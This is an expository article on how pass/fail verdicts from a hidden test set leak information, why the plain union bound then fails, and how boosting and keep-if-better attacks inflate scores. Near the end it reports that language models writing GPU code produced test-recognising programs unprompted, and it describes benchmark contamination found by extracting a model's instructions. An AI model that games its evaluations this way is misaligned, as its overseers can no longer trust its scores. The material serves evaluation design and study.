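# How pass/fail feedback leaks information from a hidden test set, and why the plain union bound then fails

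## How a hidden test set certifies a model

A hidden test set, or holdout, is a collection of labelled examples that the developer of a machine-learning model never sees and that is used only to judge the models the developer submits. The developer may be a person, a team or an AI agent. An evaluator holds the labels, runs each submitted model on the examples, counts the correct answers and reports back. In the version that reveals the least, the evaluator reports only a verdict of pass or fail, which is one bit per model.

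Tests of this kind are used when one party has to rely on a model that another party built. Kaggle contests rank entrants by their score on labels that the host withholds, and Blum and Hardt (2015) studied how to keep such rankings accurate in *The Ladder*. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) brought the pass/fail version into software development with a system that tests every new version of a model as the developer checks it in. Labelling examples takes work, so the evaluator wants to know how many are enough. Statistics gives a simple answer that holds as long as the developer does not learn from the verdicts.

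Take a requirement that Renggli and colleagues use as an example: the model's accuracy must exceed 80%, estimated to within 5 percentage points.

### True accuracy, test accuracy and the cut-off

"Accuracy" in that requirement means true accuracy, the share of the whole population of cases on which the model is right. Write it A. Nobody can observe A, because nobody has labels for the whole population. What the evaluator can observe is test accuracy, the share of the n hidden examples on which the model is right. Write it Â. (Much of the literature works with the error rate instead, which is one minus the accuracy. The mathematics is the same.)

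The 5 points are the tolerance, ε = 0.05, which is the largest gap between Â and A that the evaluator will accept. The evaluator can conclude that A exceeds 80% if Â is above 85%, and that it does not if Â is below 75%. Between those values the test is inconclusive, so the evaluator must decide beforehand whether to fail all such models, which protects against false passes, or pass them all, which protects against wrongful rejections. In ease.ml/ci, the user makes this choice.

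Suppose a cautious evaluator passes a model only when its test accuracy Â exceeds 85%. A model whose true accuracy is 80% or less can then pass only if Â exceeds its true accuracy by more than 5 points. The evaluator wants the probability of this to be at most δ, the failure probability, which is 0.0001 in the example. With this threshold, a model with a true accuracy of 83% will nearly always fail a test of the size worked out below, even though it meets the requirement.

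Â provides information about A when the developer finishes the model before the evaluator draws the n test examples at random from the population. The model is then right on each example with probability A, independently of the others. In the textbook *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2025) compares this to flipping a biased coin to estimate its bias. Swapping any test example for a fresh case from the population would not change the model, so the model has the same chance of being right on a test example as on a future case. Averaged over all the test sets the evaluator might have drawn, Â therefore equals A.

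Accuracy on the training data, by contrast, can be worthless as evidence about A. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule, one of the simplest classifiers, labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar training example. It scores 100% on the training examples because each is its own nearest neighbour. Swapping one training example also changes the rule itself. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the formula below does not automatically hold when the same sample is used both to fit the classifier and to evaluate it.

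The test examples must also come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. A test set of newspaper articles would certify the model's accuracy only on newspaper articles, however many it contained.

### How many examples one model needs

Being right on average is a weak property, because even a test set with a single example has it, and on that set every model scores either 0% or 100%. The evaluator needs to know how far a particular Â is likely to be from the true value. The standard tool for this is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

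In words: average n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, and the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by ε or more shrinks exponentially as n grows. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form for a sum S of independent variables, the i-th of which lies between a_i and b_i:

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²)

For a test set, each variable is 1 if the model gets that example right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Every range b_i − a_i is therefore 1, and the sum in the denominator is n. The count of correct answers overshoots by t = nε exactly when the test accuracy overshoots by ε. Substituting gives

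P(Â − A ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

This one-sided form bounds the chance that test accuracy is too high, which is the only error that can produce a false pass under the cautious rule. Applying the inequality in both directions also protects against scores that are too low, but puts a factor of 2 in front of the exponential. Blum and Hardt use this two-sided version. In the running example, it would require about 139 more test examples.

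The sample size follows in two steps. The evaluator wants exp(−2nε²) to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.0001 the numerator is 9.21, and with ε = 0.05 the denominator is 0.005, so n is 1,842.07, which rounds up to 1,843 examples. If the evaluator wants a tolerance of 1 percentage point instead of 5, the denominator falls to 0.0002 and n rises to about 46,000.

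Loosening the tolerance therefore saves far more labels than accepting a higher failure probability. Making the tolerance five times smaller requires 25 times as many examples, because the number required is proportional to 1/ε². Making the failure probability ten times smaller requires only 461 more examples at the 5-point tolerance, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

Hoeffding's inequality is also somewhat loose, because it holds for any true accuracy and so has to cover the worst case, a model that is right half the time and whose score fluctuates most. Bounds that use the exact shape of the binomial distribution are tighter for models whose accuracy is far from 50%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that such a bound can shrink the tolerance by a factor of up to about two. In the running example, where the dangerous case is a true accuracy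 of 80% and a test accuracy of 85%, a bound of this type reduces the number of test examples needed from 1,842 to about 1,100. Hoeffding's inequality is still the usual choice for planning because it doesn't require a guess about the accuracy and its formula fits on one line.

### How many examples H models need

An evaluator rarely builds a test set for a single model. Suppose the developer has H models, all fixed before the evaluator draws the test data, and the evaluator wants to test them all on the same n examples. Each model has a small chance of a lucky score, and with enough models, at least one will probably get one. The evaluator therefore needs a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the H models scores ε or more above its true accuracy.

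The tool here is the union bound, an elementary fact of probability: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Hoeffding's inequality caps each separate chance at exp(−2nε²), so

P(some model overshoots by ε or more) ≤ H · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving as before gives

n = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²)

This is the plain union bound. Equivalently, the evaluator divides the total failure probability δ equally among the H models, so each model's share is δ/H. With 32 models and δ = 0.0001, that share is one in 320,000. The test set must then hold 2,536 examples for a 5-point tolerance and 63,381 for a 1-point tolerance, the same figures that Renggli and colleagues list for 32 models tested without feedback.

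Testing 32 models therefore takes 38% more labels than testing one. Because ln(H/δ) = ln(H) + ln(1/δ), the models beyond the first add ln(H)/(2ε²) examples in total, whatever the value of δ. *Some Theory For Practical Classifier Validation* (2015) derives this extra term directly and concludes that it grows very slowly with the number of models. Each doubling of H adds about 139 examples at the 5-point tolerance. The table gives the totals for δ = 0.0001, rounded up to whole examples.

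| Models fixed in advance (H) | Examples at ε = 0.05 | Examples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 1,000 | 3,224 | 80,591 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,606 | 115,130 |

Certifying a million models takes only two and a half times as many examples as certifying one. At two seconds per label, the rate Renggli and colleagues assume, one person can label 2,536 examples in under an hour and a half, and 63,381 in about 35 hours.

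### What has to be independent of what

A test set can judge a million models with two and a half times the examples needed to judge one, but only if each of the H models is independent of the test data. The models may depend on one another.

The formula holds even when the models resemble one another, as long as none of them depends on the test set. Renggli and colleagues write that the sample size is easy to estimate without feedback "because all H models are independent". Read literally, this would exclude the main use of their system, in which a developer submits successive versions of one model and each version inherits most of its behaviour from the last. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (2019), a paper on a related system called ease.ml/meter, uses the same word but explains that it means the next submission does not depend on the signal the system returned for the present one.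 Blum and Hardt state the condition most clearly, requiring classifiers "fixed independently of the sample".

This is enough because the derivation applies Hoeffding's inequality to one model at a time, which requires the test examples to be independent and the model to stay fixed while they vary. The union bound doesn't require independence, since the chance that at least one of two events occurs never exceeds the sum of their chances, however the events are related.

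Similarity between models can make the plain union bound more conservative, but it never makes the bound wrong. If all 32 submissions are copies of one model, they overshoot together or not at all. The chance that at least one overshoots is then the chance that a single model does, and the other 31 shares of δ are unnecessary. If the 32 overshoots were instead independent events, each with its full share of δ as its probability, the chance of at least one would be only about five parts in a billion below δ.

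However, independence from the test data can fail even when there is only one model. If some of the hidden examples are also in the developer's training data, the guarantee no longer holds. The model may have memorised their labels, in which case its test accuracy is no better as evidence than the perfect score a nearest-neighbour rule gets on its own training set.

A model can count as "fixed" even if the developer cannot name it in advance, as is usually the case because training involves chance, for instance in a network's random starting values. Bertran and colleagues handle this by conditioning on the training data and all randomness unrelated to the test data. With these held at particular values, the model is a fixed object and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Since the guarantee holds for every such value, it also holds when the values are random. *Which Self-Improvements Should We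 Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, explicitly starts from the assumption that the test set is independent of the search procedure's randomness, the development data and the initial system. An evaluator may even draw the test examples years before anyone trains a model, provided that no information about them reaches the developer in the meantime.

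### Picking the best of H

The evaluator can score all 32 models and deploy the one with the highest test accuracy without any further correction, although this is a common worry about reused test sets. Seldin calls the underlying issue one of the most conceptually difficult points about validation: each model's score is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy, yet the winner's score is biased upwards, because a lucky score makes a model more likely to be chosen. If all 32 models had a true accuracy of exactly 80% and their scores fluctuated independently, the best of them would score about 81.6% on average over 2,536 examples.

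The plain union bound already allows for this. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the 32 models overshoots by 5 points or more. Because this covers every model at once, it covers whichever one the evaluator picks, even if the choice depends on all the scores. The winner's 1.6 points of luck are well within the tolerance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that testing many predictors and reporting only the best is easy to account for when the whole set of tested predictors is known and independent of the holdout.

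H must include every model the evaluator tested, not only those reported. If an evaluator sizes the test set for one model, at 1,842 examples, and then tests 32 models on it, they can guarantee only that the chance of at least one misleading score is at most 32 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 300, instead of the planned 1 in 10,000.

The list must also be complete before any result from the test set can influence it. An evaluator can ensure this by collecting all 32 models before releasing any verdicts. If the developer hears the verdict on model 1 before finishing model 2, model 2 may depend on the hidden labels, and the derivation above no longer applies to it.

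## What one verdict reveals, and which step of the proof fails

A pass/fail verdict can make a developer's next model depend on the hidden test labels, even though the developer never sees them. The evaluator uses the labels to compute the first model's test accuracy, then compares that accuracy with the cut-off to get the verdict. The developer acts on the verdict, perhaps by building on a change that passed or undoing one that failed. The evaluator then scores the resulting second model against the same labels that influenced it.

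A team can make its model depend on the holdout data without cheating. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), this happens as soon as the team modifies the model in response to an earlier holdout score. Bertran and colleagues ran AI research agents that could learn about the validation data only through such feedback. They kept the examples out of the agents' workspace and returned one bit per submitted model, indicating whether it beat the best so far. Each agent's final model was therefore a function of the training data and the string of bits.

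A developer can also learn a verdict without being told it. When the ease.ml/ci system of Renggli and colleagues runs without feedback, it emails each result to an address the developer cannot read and accepts every new version, pass or fail. If it rejected failing versions, the developer could infer the verdicts from the rejections. Sun and colleagues similarly criticise some earlier methods for self-improving AI systems for restricting feedback without accounting for the information in decisions about which modifications to keep.

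### A test set with three examples

A test set with three examples is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each label is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so every model has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. As in a Kaggle contest, the developer can see the inputs but not the labels, and submits a list of three predictions. The evaluator passes a submission if at least two predictions are right.

The developer first submits 111. After a pass, the second submission is 110. After a fail, it is 000. There are eight equally likely sets of hidden labels:

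| Hidden labels | Correct in 111 | Verdict | Second submission | Correct in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | pass | 110 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | pass | 110 | 3 |
| 101 | 2 | pass | 110 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | pass | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | fail | 000 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | fail | 000 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | fail | 000 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | fail | 000 | 3 |

One of the two submissions is perfect when the labels are 111, 110 or 000, which is 3 cases out of 8. A submission fixed in advance matches all three labels with probability 1/8, so by the plain union bound, the probability that at least one of two such submissions is perfect is at most 2/8. The developer exceeds that limit by using a single bit of feedback.

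The second submission's score is also biased. Averaged over the eight rows, it gets two of three labels right, so its average test accuracy is 67%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

Bayes' rule explains where the extra 17 points come from. Before the verdict, the first label is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, then 111 passes unless both of the other labels are 0, so it passes with probability 3/4. Overall, 111 passes half the time. Therefore

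P(first label is 1 | pass) = (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4

The same holds for the other two labels, and after a fail each label is 0 with probability 3/4. The developer does not know any label for certain but now has a better-than-even chance of guessing each one correctly.

On a test set of realistic size, one verdict reveals much less about each label. With 1,843 coin-flip labels and a pass mark of more than half correct, a pass for the all-ones submission raises the probability that any particular label is 1 from 50% to only about 50.9%, so large distortions require many verdicts.

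### Where the proof breaks

The proof of the plain union bound adds up each model's chance of overshooting and caps each chance with Hoeffding's inequality. Once the system releases the pass/fail bit, adding the chances remains valid, but the proof can no longer use Hoeffding's inequality to cap the second model's chance. Renggli and colleagues write that at that point "one cannot use union bound anymore", which is fair as shorthand for the whole guarantee.

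In the three-example case, the first submission is perfect with probability 1/8. The second is perfect on two of the eight label sets, so with probability 1/4. The two can't both be perfect, so the probability that one of them is perfect is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. The plain calculation is wrong because it uses 1/8 for the second submission as well.

Hoeffding's inequality itself fails for the second submission. For a fixed submission with a true accuracy of 50%, it caps the chance of a perfect score on three examples at exp(−2 × 3 × 0.5²), or 0.223. The first submission's 0.125 is well below the cap and the second submission's 0.25 is above it. (Two caps of 0.223 add up to 0.446, which is more than 3/8, so the formula for the total happens to hold here. It holds only because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for such a small test, and the proof no longer supports it.)

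The inequality requires a model that stays the same while the test examples vary, but the second submission changes with them. When the hidden labels are 110, the first submission, 111, passes, and the developer then submits 110. If the first hidden label changes to 0, 111 fails and the developer submits 000 instead.

Let S be the hidden test set, v(S) the verdict on the first model, and g the developer's rule for choosing the second model, which is therefore g(v(S)). Hoeffding's inequality applies to g(pass) and g(fail), because each is a fixed list (110 and 000), but not to g(v(S)), which is 110 on some test sets and 000 on the rest. The developer submits 110 only when 111 has passed, and on those test sets 110 is perfect with probability 1/4 instead of the usual 1/8.

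Given a pass, both of the inequality's assumptions about the examples are false. The list 110 has a true accuracy of 1/2, but it is right on the first example with probability 3/4 and on the third with probability 1/4. The examples are also not independent. The first two labels are both 1 in half of the remaining label sets, but if they were independent the fraction would be 9/16.

Blum and Hardt locate the failure in the same place. They write each new classifier as a function of the earlier classifiers and the answers to them, and conclude that Hoeffding's bound no longer controls its score. Dwork and colleagues note more generally that an analysis may be reliable for every fixed value of the earlier results, but the analyst runs it on the results that actually came out, and those depend on the data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, say more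 cautiously that such inequalities "no longer apply directly". Hoeffding's inequality can still be used indirectly, because it applies to each list the developer might have submitted, and counting all three (111, 110 and 000) gives a valid limit of 3/8.

Because this step fails, the evaluator can no longer use the plain formula to bound the chance that the second model's score is misleading. The score may still be very close to the model's true accuracy, for example if the developer ignored the verdict or responded to it with a real improvement.

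### How much one verdict gives away

A verdict is one bit long, but it carries a full bit of information only if pass and fail are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p over all the test sets the evaluator might have drawn, the average information in its verdict is the entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A verdict reveals on average 1 bit when the submission's probability p of passing is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10%, and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. A submission that is sure to fail or sure to pass reveals nothing about the hidden labels, because the developer could have predicted the verdict.

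In the running example, with 1,843 test examples and a cut-off of 85%, the verdict reveals most about models whose true accuracy is close to the cut-off:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing | Average information in the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 1 in a million | 0.00 |
| 83% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 84% | 12% | 0.53 |
| 85% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 87% | 99.4% | 0.05 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

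A developer who did not know whether a model's true accuracy was 80% or 90% would learn a lot from its verdict, but that knowledge is just as useful on fresh cases. Overfitting comes from information about the chance features of this particular test set, such as a surplus of examples that one kind of model gets right. These features decide the verdict when the model's true accuracy is near the cut-off.

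Entropy also limits how far one verdict can inflate the next score on average. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, quote a bound by Russo and Zou on the bias that arises when an analyst chooses an analysis in the light of the data. For accuracy on n test examples, it becomes

average inflation ≤ √(I / 2n)

where I is the information that the choice of model contains about the test data, in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693). When a single verdict is the only link between the two, I cannot exceed the verdict's entropy. With 1,843 examples, a full bit can inflate the next model's test accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points on average, and a verdict worth 0.08 bits by at most 0.4 points. In the three-example case the limit is 34 points and the actual inflation is 17.

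These are averages, but an evaluator who has promised a failure probability of 0.0001 is worried about rare events. A verdict that carries little information on average can be very informative when the unlikely result occurs. If a model has a 1% chance of passing, a fail carries about 0.01 bits and a pass carries 6.6. Smith (2017) similarly notes in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a hypothesis test's chance of a false alarm, given the earlier results that led an analyst to choose it, may be much higher than its nominal level.

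The model with a true accuracy of 80% has at most a 0.0001 chance of passing. If it does pass and the developer then submits a near-copy, the near-copy's score will very probably be inflated too, so its chance of misleading the evaluator rises from at most 0.0001 to almost 1. Averaged over both verdicts, that chance is still tiny, because the first model was so unlikely to pass.

For measures of information that bound the leak in rare cases as well as on average, Smith gives the rule that a procedure leaking k bits can multiply small probabilities by about 2^k. The three-example case matches this exactly, since one bit doubled the second submission's chance of a perfect score from 1/8 to 1/4.

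No rule this simple is known for average information. Dwork and colleagues calculate that if a message carries k bits on average, an event with probability δ without the leak may have probability as high as k / (2 log₂(1/δ)). For k = 0.08 and δ = 0.0001, this is 0.003, or 30 times the planned failure probability. A single pass/fail verdict can at most double the risk, because it has only two possible values. But the calculation shows that an evaluator cannot bound the risk from several verdicts by adding up their entropies and multiplying the failure probability by 2 to the power of the total.

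### Multiple testing and contamination are different problems

Test scores can be too high for two other reasons that people often confuse with adaptive choice. The first is ordinary multiple testing, the problem that the plain union bound solves. Sosa and Betancourt give the example of 100 independent tests for effects that do not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%, even if the analyst planned all 100 tests before seeing any data.

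The second is contamination, in which test items or their answers get into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports evidence of it in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents. In one task about musical harmony, the hidden test checks four vocal ranges that the instructions do not mention. When researchers got the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A pass/fail bit is far too small to transmit that much information. Contamination can occur without any verdict, so it can spoil even the first score a model receives.

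Adaptive choice remains a problem even if the test items stay secret, as Allouah and Duchi point out. If the evaluator also kept every verdict secret, this problem would disappear, but multiple testing and contamination would continue as before. Drawing fresh test data for each model would also remove the problem, though Sun and colleagues note that errors from multiple testing would remain.

The literature uses looser vocabulary. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of language-model benchmarks, describes how researchers gradually select methods that suit a popular benchmark, and calls the result "effectively contaminating the benchmark". *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents exploit shortcuts, discusses repeated queries to one holdout under the heading of contamination, but separates them from two other routes: samples from a common source that end up in both the training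 and test data, and test samples that nearly duplicate training samples.

The broad usage is harmless for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe a score. It is less helpful to an evaluator, because the two problems it covers need different remedies. Searching the training data for test items will find nothing if the developer has only seen verdicts, and a test set large enough to withstand adaptive choice gives no protection against a model that has memorised the answers.

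### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

The plain union bound still holds under feedback if the developer fixes the models before the evaluator draws the test data. Suppose the developer commits to 32 complete models in advance, submits them one at a time, and stops at the first pass. The verdicts determine how many models the evaluator tests and which one the developer keeps, but they cannot change the list. The guarantee covers all 32 models at once, so it covers whichever one the developer keeps.

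The same argument holds if the developer uses the verdicts to choose the order of submission. Dwork and colleagues state the principle for any class of functions. If the sample is large enough to guarantee accuracy for every function in the class at once, it does not matter whether the analyst chooses functions from that class adaptively.

In the three-example case, the developer could have committed to submitting only the lists 111 and 110, and used the first verdict only to decide whether to submit the second. A perfect score would have been possible only if the labels were 111 or 110, and the limit of 2/8 would have held. The limit failed because the developer planned to submit a third list, 000, if the first verdict was a fail.

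H must therefore count every model on the list, including those the developer never submits. For example, a developer might fix a grid of 1,000 training configurations, including training data and random seeds, and let the verdicts guide a search that tries only 32 of them. At a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 0.0001, the evaluator needs the 3,224 examples for 1,000 models, because 2,536 would be enough only if the 32 models were named in advance. If the developer responds to a fail by adding a configuration that was not on the grid, the guarantee no longer holds, even with the larger test set.

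## How repeated verdicts build up into overfitting

Each verdict reveals a little about the hidden labels, and a developer who combines hundreds of verdicts can learn a lot about them. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with their boosting attack, which turns random guesses into a high test score without any knowledge of the task.

### Voting on random guesses

The attack is easiest to follow with coin-flip labels, as in the three-example test set, where every submission is a list of predictions with a true accuracy of 50%. With n test items, the developer takes four steps:

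1. Submit k lists of random predictions.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right and discard the others.
3. For each test item, take a majority vote among the remaining lists.
4. Submit the list of winning answers.

Blum and Hardt wrote the attack for Kaggle's leaderboard, which gave scores to five decimal places, but the second step uses only whether each score reaches 50%. Pass/fail verdicts with a 50% pass mark are therefore enough to carry out the attack.

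The k random lists are not adaptive, because the developer could have written all of them before the evaluator drew the test set. The plain union bound therefore covers them, and their scores are trustworthy. The only badly inflated score is that of the final list, which is the only list that depends on the verdicts.

### How large the error gets

The inflation starts with a small advantage in each list that passes. A random list gets half of the labels right on average, and its test accuracy varies from list to list with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 4,000 test items that is 0.8 percentage points. The lists that pass are the upper half of this distribution. For a bell curve, the average of the upper half lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the middle. Each prediction in a passing list is therefore right with probability

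1/2 + √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

which is 50.63% when n is 4,000.

The failing lists are just as useful. A list that is right on 49.37% of the items becomes right on 50.63% if the developer inverts every prediction in it. Suppose the developer does this, so that all k lists vote. On any given item, the right answer leads by 2k/√(2πn) votes on average, while chance shifts the margin by about √k votes. With 400 lists and 4,000 items, the average lead is 5 votes and the typical chance variation is 20. That is still a weak signal, but the lead grows in proportion to k and the noise only in proportion to √k. Dividing one by the other gives the vote's accuracy on the test set:

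test accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. For 400 lists and 4,000 items, the final list's test accuracy is Φ(0.25), or 60%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the verdicts contain no information about items outside the test set. If the developer discards the failing lists, as in Blum and Hardt's version, only about 200 lists are included in the vote and the test accuracy is 57%.

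When k is much smaller than n, test accuracy exceeds true accuracy by about √(k/n)/π. The table compares this excess with the largest gap that the plain union bound would allow for k models at a failure probability of 0.05, again with 4,000 test items.

| Submissions (k) | Test accuracy of the vote | Excess over true accuracy (points) | Gap allowed by the plain union bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
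| 25 | 52.5% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 55.0% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 60.0% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 1,600 | 69.3% | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 | 78.8% | 28.8 | 3.8 |

The average excess overtakes the plain bound after a little more than 30 submissions. The gap then widens quickly, because quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the excess but adds only a few tenths of a point to the bound.

The evaluator needs about 40 labeled test items per submission to hold the attack's average excess to 5 points, or about 16,000 for 400 submissions. The plain union bound gives only 3,041 for 400 models at the same tolerance, even with a failure probability of 0.0001.

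Blum and Hardt prove that the √(k/n) growth holds without the bell-curve approximation. With probability at least 2/3, the final list's error rate on the test set is at least a constant times √(k/n) below one half. No other way of using k verdicts can widen this gap by more than a constant factor, because k verdicts allow only a limited number of feedback histories.

### The attack in simulation

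Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 coin-flip labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. Each list covered all 12,000 items, and the attack did not require knowing which ones counted toward the leaderboard. The other 8,000 labels served as an independent test set, since no feedback depended on them. The results are averages over five runs.

On the 8,000 independent labels, the final list's error rate stayed close to 50%, as expected for random guesses. The leaderboard showed an error rate well below that, and the gap grew rapidly with the number of submissions. To anyone watching only the leaderboard, this would have looked like steady progress.

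In one version of the simulation, the leaderboard rounded its scores to steps of 1.58 points, about twice the standard deviation of a random list's score. Its error rates were still the lowest of all the curves. A third curve showed the Ladder, a rule that releases new information only when a submission beats the best earlier one. This curve stayed within the range expected from luck among k random lists, although *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a different attack that does bias the Ladder.

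The attack still works when the test inputs are hidden as well as the labels. A developer who submits a program can have it give a random but repeatable answer to every possible input, for example by scrambling the input's digits into a 0 or a 1. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) uses random assignments of this kind to extend its attacks to test sets whose inputs the developer has never seen. The extension requires only that the test inputs all differ.

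### A developer who keeps whatever scores better

An ordinary way of developing a model has a similar effect to submitting random lists. A developer makes a small change, asks whether the new version scored better than the current one, and keeps the change only if it did.

Suppose a developer tries 30 changes on the 1,843-example test set. Each change alters the model's answers on 20 test examples, with no overlap between changes. An altered answer is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so none of the changes affects the model's true accuracy.

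Such a change typically shifts the number of right answers by four or five, up or down. The developer keeps the changes that happened to gain right answers and undoes those that lost some. On average, about 12 of the 30 changes are kept, and each adds 4.3 right answers. By the end, the model has about 53 more right answers than its true accuracy warrants, which inflates its test accuracy by 2.9 points, more than half of the 5-point tolerance.

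If the developer had instead tested the 30 changes separately on the original model and kept only the best one, the expected gain would have been much smaller, about 9 right answers or half a point. Keeping each change as it succeeds adds up the good luck from all 30. Because the changes affect different examples, the final version is the luckiest of all 2³⁰ combinations of them, about a billion models, although the evaluator tested only 31.

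In real development, some changes are useful and others are worthless, and the verdicts do not separate them well. A change that raises true accuracy by 0.1 points adds fewer than two right answers on average on this test set. If it alters 20 answers, the developer will undo it about four times in ten. Useful changes are still kept more often than worthless ones, so the model may well get better, but its score will rise by more than its true accuracy.

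Acharya and Suresh use the same mechanism as an attack. The developer divides the test items into blocks and starts with a list that gives the same answer everywhere. Each later list switches one more block to a second answer. The score rises if the second answer is more common in that block and falls if the first is. The final list uses the more common answer in every block. For coin-flip labels, the excess is about 0.4 × √(k/n), slightly more than with the boosting attack. With as many comparisons as test items, each block shrinks to a single item and the developer recovers every label.

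Here too, the developer can write every list except the last in advance. Acharya and Suresh conclude that choosing the intermediate submissions adaptively helps by at most constant and logarithmic factors. An evaluator who looks for suspicious reactions to individual verdicts could therefore miss the attack until the final submission.

### A theorem for keep-if-better loops

AI systems now run this kind of loop automatically. A language model proposes a new version of a program, a test harness scores it, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores higher. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a program's score in this setting if programs can behave differently on test instances they recognise.

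The exact assumption has two parts. First, a program can tell which of several equally common groups an instance belongs to, for example by reading the size of the input. Second, for any way of dividing the groups into three sets, some of which may be empty, some program scores σ above a baseline on the first set, σ below it on the second, and exactly the baseline on the third. The reference program scores the baseline on every group.

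The developer arranges the groups in pairs and submits one program for each pair. The program does well on the first group, badly on the second, and otherwise matches the reference. Its true score equals the baseline because the two groups are equally common in the population. But in a finite test set, one group usually has a few more instances by chance. The program beats the reference when the first group is larger, so the developer learns from the verdict which group the test set over-represents.

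After k comparisons, covering k pairs of groups, the developer writes a final program that does well on the larger group of each pair and badly on the smaller. Its true score is still exactly the baseline, but its measured score exceeds this on average by at least

(σ/8) × √(2k/n)

where n is the number of test instances, which must be at least four times the number of groups. The growth is again proportional to √(k/n). Gallego also checked the argument by computer in the proof language Lean, taking two classical probability inequalities as given.

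The smallest case the theorem covers has a test set of 48 instances in 12 groups and a developer who makes six comparisons. If each program scores 100 out of 100 on the instances it favours and 0 on those it neglects, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least about 3 points. Gallego's simulation gave 14. The formula has the right form, but its constant is conservative by a factor of more than four.

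A second part of the theorem applies to single runs, where the inflation is at least half of the guaranteed average with probability at least 1 − exp(−k/256). For six comparisons this bound is only about 2%, so it becomes useful only when there are hundreds.

The proof compares every candidate with the same fixed reference, whereas a real keep-if-better loop compares each candidate with the current best version, which changes. Gallego replies that most harnesses report full scores, from which a developer can work out any comparison. If the evaluator releases only a verdict, a small change to the construction is needed. The developer can build each new candidate from the current best version and change its behaviour on one more pair of groups. The two versions differ only on that pair, so the verdict reveals the same bit as before. A developer who keeps the successful changes and ignores what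 the failures reveal still gets about half of the inflation.

The theorem establishes what a developer could do with the verdicts, but its proof uses a strategy designed to exploit the test set, which an ordinary developer may not follow. Gallego argues that the gap between what is possible and what ordinary developers do is small in practice, because language models that wrote code for graphics chips produced programs of the kind the proof requires without being told to.

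### A pass mark out of reach

All of these calculations assume that each verdict could easily have gone either way. The boosting attack on 4,000 coin-flip labels works best with a pass mark of 50%, where 400 verdicts inflate the final score by 10 points. If the pass mark is 50.8%, one standard deviation higher, 400 verdicts add about 8 points, even if the developer gives the rarer passes more weight in the vote. At 51.6%, they add about 4.5 points. At 53.2%, there is a 99% chance that all 400 random lists fail, and the developer learns almost nothing.

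A high fixed pass mark therefore protects against overfitting. In the running example, models with a true accuracy of 80% almost never reach the 85% cut-off. Random variations on them will fail too, so submitting those will not help the developer.

The protection weakens once the developer has models near the cut-off. For example, two models might both score 85% on the test set but disagree on 184 of its 1,843 examples. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one model is right on each of those 184. The developer can submit random mixtures of the two models and run the boosting attack on the disagreements alone. After 100 verdicts, the vote picks the correct label on about 72% of the disputed examples instead of 50%, which raises test accuracy by 2.2 points with no gain in true accuracy. This is still some way from a false pass, because the developer had to start with models that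 were truly about 85% accurate.

A verdict of "better than the current version" has no such safety margin. A small change to a model usually leaves its score close to the old one, so the two possible verdicts are often about equally likely. The score to beat also rises with the developer's score, so it always stays within reach.

### Models that cannot treat items separately

Lucky gains add up only if they come from different parts of the test set. If all 30 worthless changes had affected the same 20 examples, and the model had already been right on half of them, the total gain could not have exceeded 10 right answers, or about half a point. Many real changes overlap this way. A different learning rate or a longer training run tends to change a model's answers on the same borderline cases, and the developer cannot choose which answers will change.

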